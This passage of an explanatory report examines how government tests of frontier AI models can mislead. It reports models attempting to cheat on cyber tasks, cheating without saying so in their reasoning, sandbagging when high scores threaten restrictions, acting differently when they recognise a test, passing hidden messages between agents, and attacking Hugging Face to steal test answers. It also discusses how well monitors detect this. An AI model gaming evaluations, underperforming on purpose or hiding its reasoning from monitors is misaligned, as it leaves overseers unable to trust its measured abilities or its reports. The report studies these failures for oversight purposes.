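CAISI could have been the best check on AISI, since both test models from American developers. But in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

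These events came too late to affect the 2025 tests, but because of them, a reader who doubts an AISI result about an American model can no longer look for a second official assessment.

One joint comparison became public. *AI Radar #35*, by againstmoloch, reports that AISI and CAISI both found Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, capable at cyber tasks but not close to the frontier. Agreement of this kind between two governments' testers on a named model was missing for the American models of 2025. The Kimi K3 finding can't fill that gap because it doesn't cover any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

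The US government also wrote a framework for testing frontier models, but has kept it secret. According to the Center for AI Safety, which draws on press reports, companies can voluntarily submit a model before release for a government review that lasts up to 30 days and covers cyber abilities. Officials briefed the major AI companies on 4 August 2026. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

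The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key ones despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index lists 30 records withheld in full, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

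Outsiders cannot tell without the text whether the framework sets its own thresholds, or how any such thresholds compare with OpenAI's High and Critical. A company could truthfully announce that its model had been through the government's review, and the public would learn almost nothing from the announcement. The framework apparently offers no check for biology, chemistry or autonomy.

The United Nations published a broader assessment in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. It covers seven areas:

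| Area of the UN report | Closest subject in this comparison |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Capability trends, including autonomy |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Cyber, and misuse more generally |
| Management, governance and reliability | Thresholds, safeguards and testing |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Little direct overlap |
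| Economic implications | None |
| Human rights, information and democracy | None |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | None ("autonomy" here means people's, not models') |

None of the seven is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, and the panel doesn't rule on individual models. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This warning and AISI's finding that the best safeguards had become much harder to break can both be true if capabilities grew faster than protections did. The warning also applies to the precautions of 2025, because a company that adds safeguards when it can't rule out a danger is relying on them to work.

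The panel isn't fully separate from the International Report either. Bengio, who chairs that report, issued a message with the journalist Maria Ressa when the panel's report came out. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than the UN's involvement might suggest.

### How a test can mislead

Independent evidence can still be wrong. The main errors leave different traces and affect some domains more than others.

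| Possible error | How it shows | Domains most affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold or small computing budget | The score rises with better tools or more tokens | Cyber, autonomy | Too low |
| No fine-tuning | A fine-tuned copy of the model scores higher | Biology, chemistry | Too low |
| Leaked questions | The score falls on new questions of the same difficulty | Software, public cyber benchmarks | Too high |
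| Cheating | Transcripts contain forbidden shortcuts | Cyber, autonomy | Too high |
| Evaluation gap | Results in real use differ from results in the test | Biology, cyber | Either |
| Test recognition | The model behaves differently when it suspects a test | Autonomy and loss of control | Either |

An official score that is too low makes a developer's conclusion that its model is below a threshold look better supported than it is, and makes a precaution look excessive. A score that is too high has the opposite effect. If the developer's own test has the same fault, the two results will still agree, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

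### Scores that may be too low

AISI measured how much elicitation matters by improving the scaffold around one leading model. Over two weeks, its staff rewrote the model's instructions, improved its tool for running commands, and changed how it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used, so a tester with the unoptimised scaffold would need nearly eight times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.13).

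Ten points may not sound like much, but it can be worth months of progress. Take METR's curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assume that it also fits cyber tasks. If a model goes from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length, its time horizon has grown by a factor of:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 1.64

Two weeks of work on the scaffold, with no change to the model, produced as much improvement as models would make in almost six months at AISI's rate of one doubling every eight months.

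The size of the gain from scaffolding is somewhat uncertain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its main text that performance improved on its "development set", the usual name for the tasks that engineers practise on, but the caption to its chart implies that the practice tasks were separate from the scored ones. If AISI tuned the scaffold on the tasks it used for the score, the gain on new tasks could be smaller. AISI also found signs on the public software benchmark SWE-bench that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds was shrinking, though it couldn't tell whether models needed them less or the benchmark had become too easy.

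Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the scaffold experiment and up to 40 times as many on its cyber range in 2026. It acknowledges that it did not maximise the computing power available to models in the tests behind the Trends Report. This hardly affects a biology question that a model can answer in 400 words, but a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long cyber or software task fails it.

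Developers can make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber abilities in some models than pre-release testing found. If a developer concludes from such testing that its model is below a threshold, and AISI's scores agree, the reason may be that the developer tested as weakly as AISI did.

The importance of fine-tuning depends on who the attacker is. Someone who uses a closed model through a website can't retrain it freely, so AISI's tests without fine-tuning match that person's situation fairly well. These tests are a poorer guide to what a group could do with stolen model weights, a danger that Anthropic's and OpenAI's security requirements address. They would also understate what people can do with an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

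A lack of fine-tuning should matter most in biology and chemistry, where developers train models hardest to refuse, although AISI's results suggest that refusals alone don't stop testers from measuring most of a model's ability. AISI's best attacks on safeguards extracted forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI often couldn't test how much a model would improve if trained on good examples of laboratory advice, which is the larger uncertainty.

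### Scores that may be too high

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers during training. This is mainly a problem for public benchmarks, which the International Report relies on more than AISI does. AISI wrote its biology and chemistry questions privately, so leaks are less likely to explain why models beat its experts. But AISI usually tests a model on the company's own servers, so the company receives the questions each time. The test stays fair only if nobody trains on them.

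New questions protect better against leaks. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, announced an evaluation platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If models score much lower there than on similar public tests, leaks will be a likely reason.

Leaked test answers probably don't explain the overall trend in 2025. Scores rose both on public benchmarks and on AISI's private tasks, which are much less likely to leak. But a few memorised answers could still push a single model's score past the developer's threshold, and the developer would then be unable to rule out a danger that didn't exist.

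Models can also get the right result by breaking the rules. In July 2026, the AISI paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined sometimes attempted to cheat on its cyber tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if the rules forbid it or it falls outside the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with 475 runs per model.

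These are rates of attempts, not of successes. AISI reads through transcripts before it publishes any capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated its way to a score in those results. Suppose that this check had failed completely, and that the models of 2025 had cheated as often as the worst of the five. A true success rate of 36% would then have looked like 50%. On the same curve as before, the time horizon would be about twice as long as it should be:

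(0.64 ÷ 0.36)^(1 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 2

That is one doubling, or eight months of progress by AISI's estimate. An error of that size would be serious in a decision about one model, but it is small compared with the growth between early 2023 and mid-2025, when the horizon doubled about three and a half times. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, so cheating probably doesn't explain the rising scores.

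Cheating has also affected evaluations outside AISI. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman, discusses the problem, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. From May 2026, agents in separate cyber tests at OpenAI found ways to leave each other messages and help each other finish, and the company didn't notice at first. If a developer misses this kind of help, it credits one model with the work of several. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents later attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cyber test.

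### The evaluation gap

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and attribute it to benchmarks that don't measure the skill they are meant to measure, differences between tests and real use, and the impossibility of testing every situation in advance.

Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models that did well on benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

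Tests can overstate or understate dangerous abilities. Biology tests appear to overstate what novices gain from AI, judging by the large laboratory trial. AISI's scores on written tests therefore make a developer's caution about novices look more justified than the laboratory evidence does.

Cyber tests can have the opposite fault. A model may fail a whole attack because it gets stuck on something that a person could fix in a minute. For example, a model that gets through each stage of a nine-stage attack 90% of the time would complete the whole attack alone 39% of the time (0.9^9). If a person could rescue it in half of the cases where it gets stuck, its success rate per stage would rise to 95% and its overall rate to 63%.

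How much this affects the comparison depends on the threshold's wording. OpenAI's High threshold in cyber concerns what a model can automate, so a test of the model alone is reasonably close to it. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much a model helps attackers, which a test without people could badly underestimate. AISI's 2025 range results therefore support OpenAI's conclusions better than Google DeepMind's.

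Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the chemistry and biology tests overstate or understate the danger. Most of these tests evaluate one AI system at a time, but an attacker could combine several.

### Models that recognise a test

As Bengio and colleagues warned, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this can change how they perform. In some experiments, models told that high scores would lead to restrictions scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

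AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to look for deliberate underperformance. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI also confirmed that some models can underperform subtly when told to, though nobody had seen a model do so unprompted during an evaluation.

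The monitor found no sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts. If sandbagging had occurred in more than about 0.11% of such runs (3 ÷ 2,700), the monitor would probably have found at least one case, provided that it could detect every case and the runs were independent. If it detected only one case in ten, this upper limit rises to 1.1%. Both limits apply to the average across many models, so a model that AISI tested only a few dozen times could have sandbagged more often without being caught.

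In 2026, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which weakens this reassurance. A model might likewise underperform on purpose without writing down why, and a monitor that searches for stated intentions would miss it. The transcripts are good evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail tests in 2025, but they can't rule out deliberate underperformance that the models didn't mention.

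Sandbagging would affect the comparison more seriously than most errors because it could mislead AISI and a developer in the same way. Both would report low scores, which would seem to confirm each other. The danger is greatest in tests of autonomy and loss of control, which partly measure the model's own tendencies. Safeguards could also look too strong if a model refuses harmful requests more carefully when it detects signs of a test.

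### Whether testing models is enough

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first edition of the International Report, argues that a better test of the model would not be enough to establish safety. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazards in software-controlled systems for decades. In that field, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, the people it affects and the organisation's goals, so a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

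Dobbe adds that the first edition didn't explain how its authors chose which risks to include. He isn't surprised that they found technical risk assessments severely limited, because such methods aren't designed to deal with social context. He welcomes their acknowledgement that system safety approaches are needed, but objects that the executive summary omits it. If he is right, AISI and the developers could agree about a model's abilities and still both miss risks that depend on its social context.

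The February 2026 edition gives a partial answer. Bengio and colleagues write that understanding the risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different people use a system and what happens as a result. They also discuss market pressures, institutions and society's ability to recover from harm. The edition lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer.

Capability tests are also useful because governments and companies have to make some decisions before a model is in use, when there are no deployments to study. An engineer analysing the hazards of a hospital's entire computer network, for example, would still want to know whether a new model can break into it. Without capability tests, the engineer would have to guess at one of the most important inputs to the analysis.

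Dobbe's argument is strongest against readers who take "threshold not reached" to mean "safe". A test run without safeguards would give Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same score, because they are the same model, but the risk from each depends on who can use it and with what protections. In the AI-assisted attacks of late 2026, the danger also depended on which organisations had left known weaknesses unfixed, which no one could have learned from a model's score.
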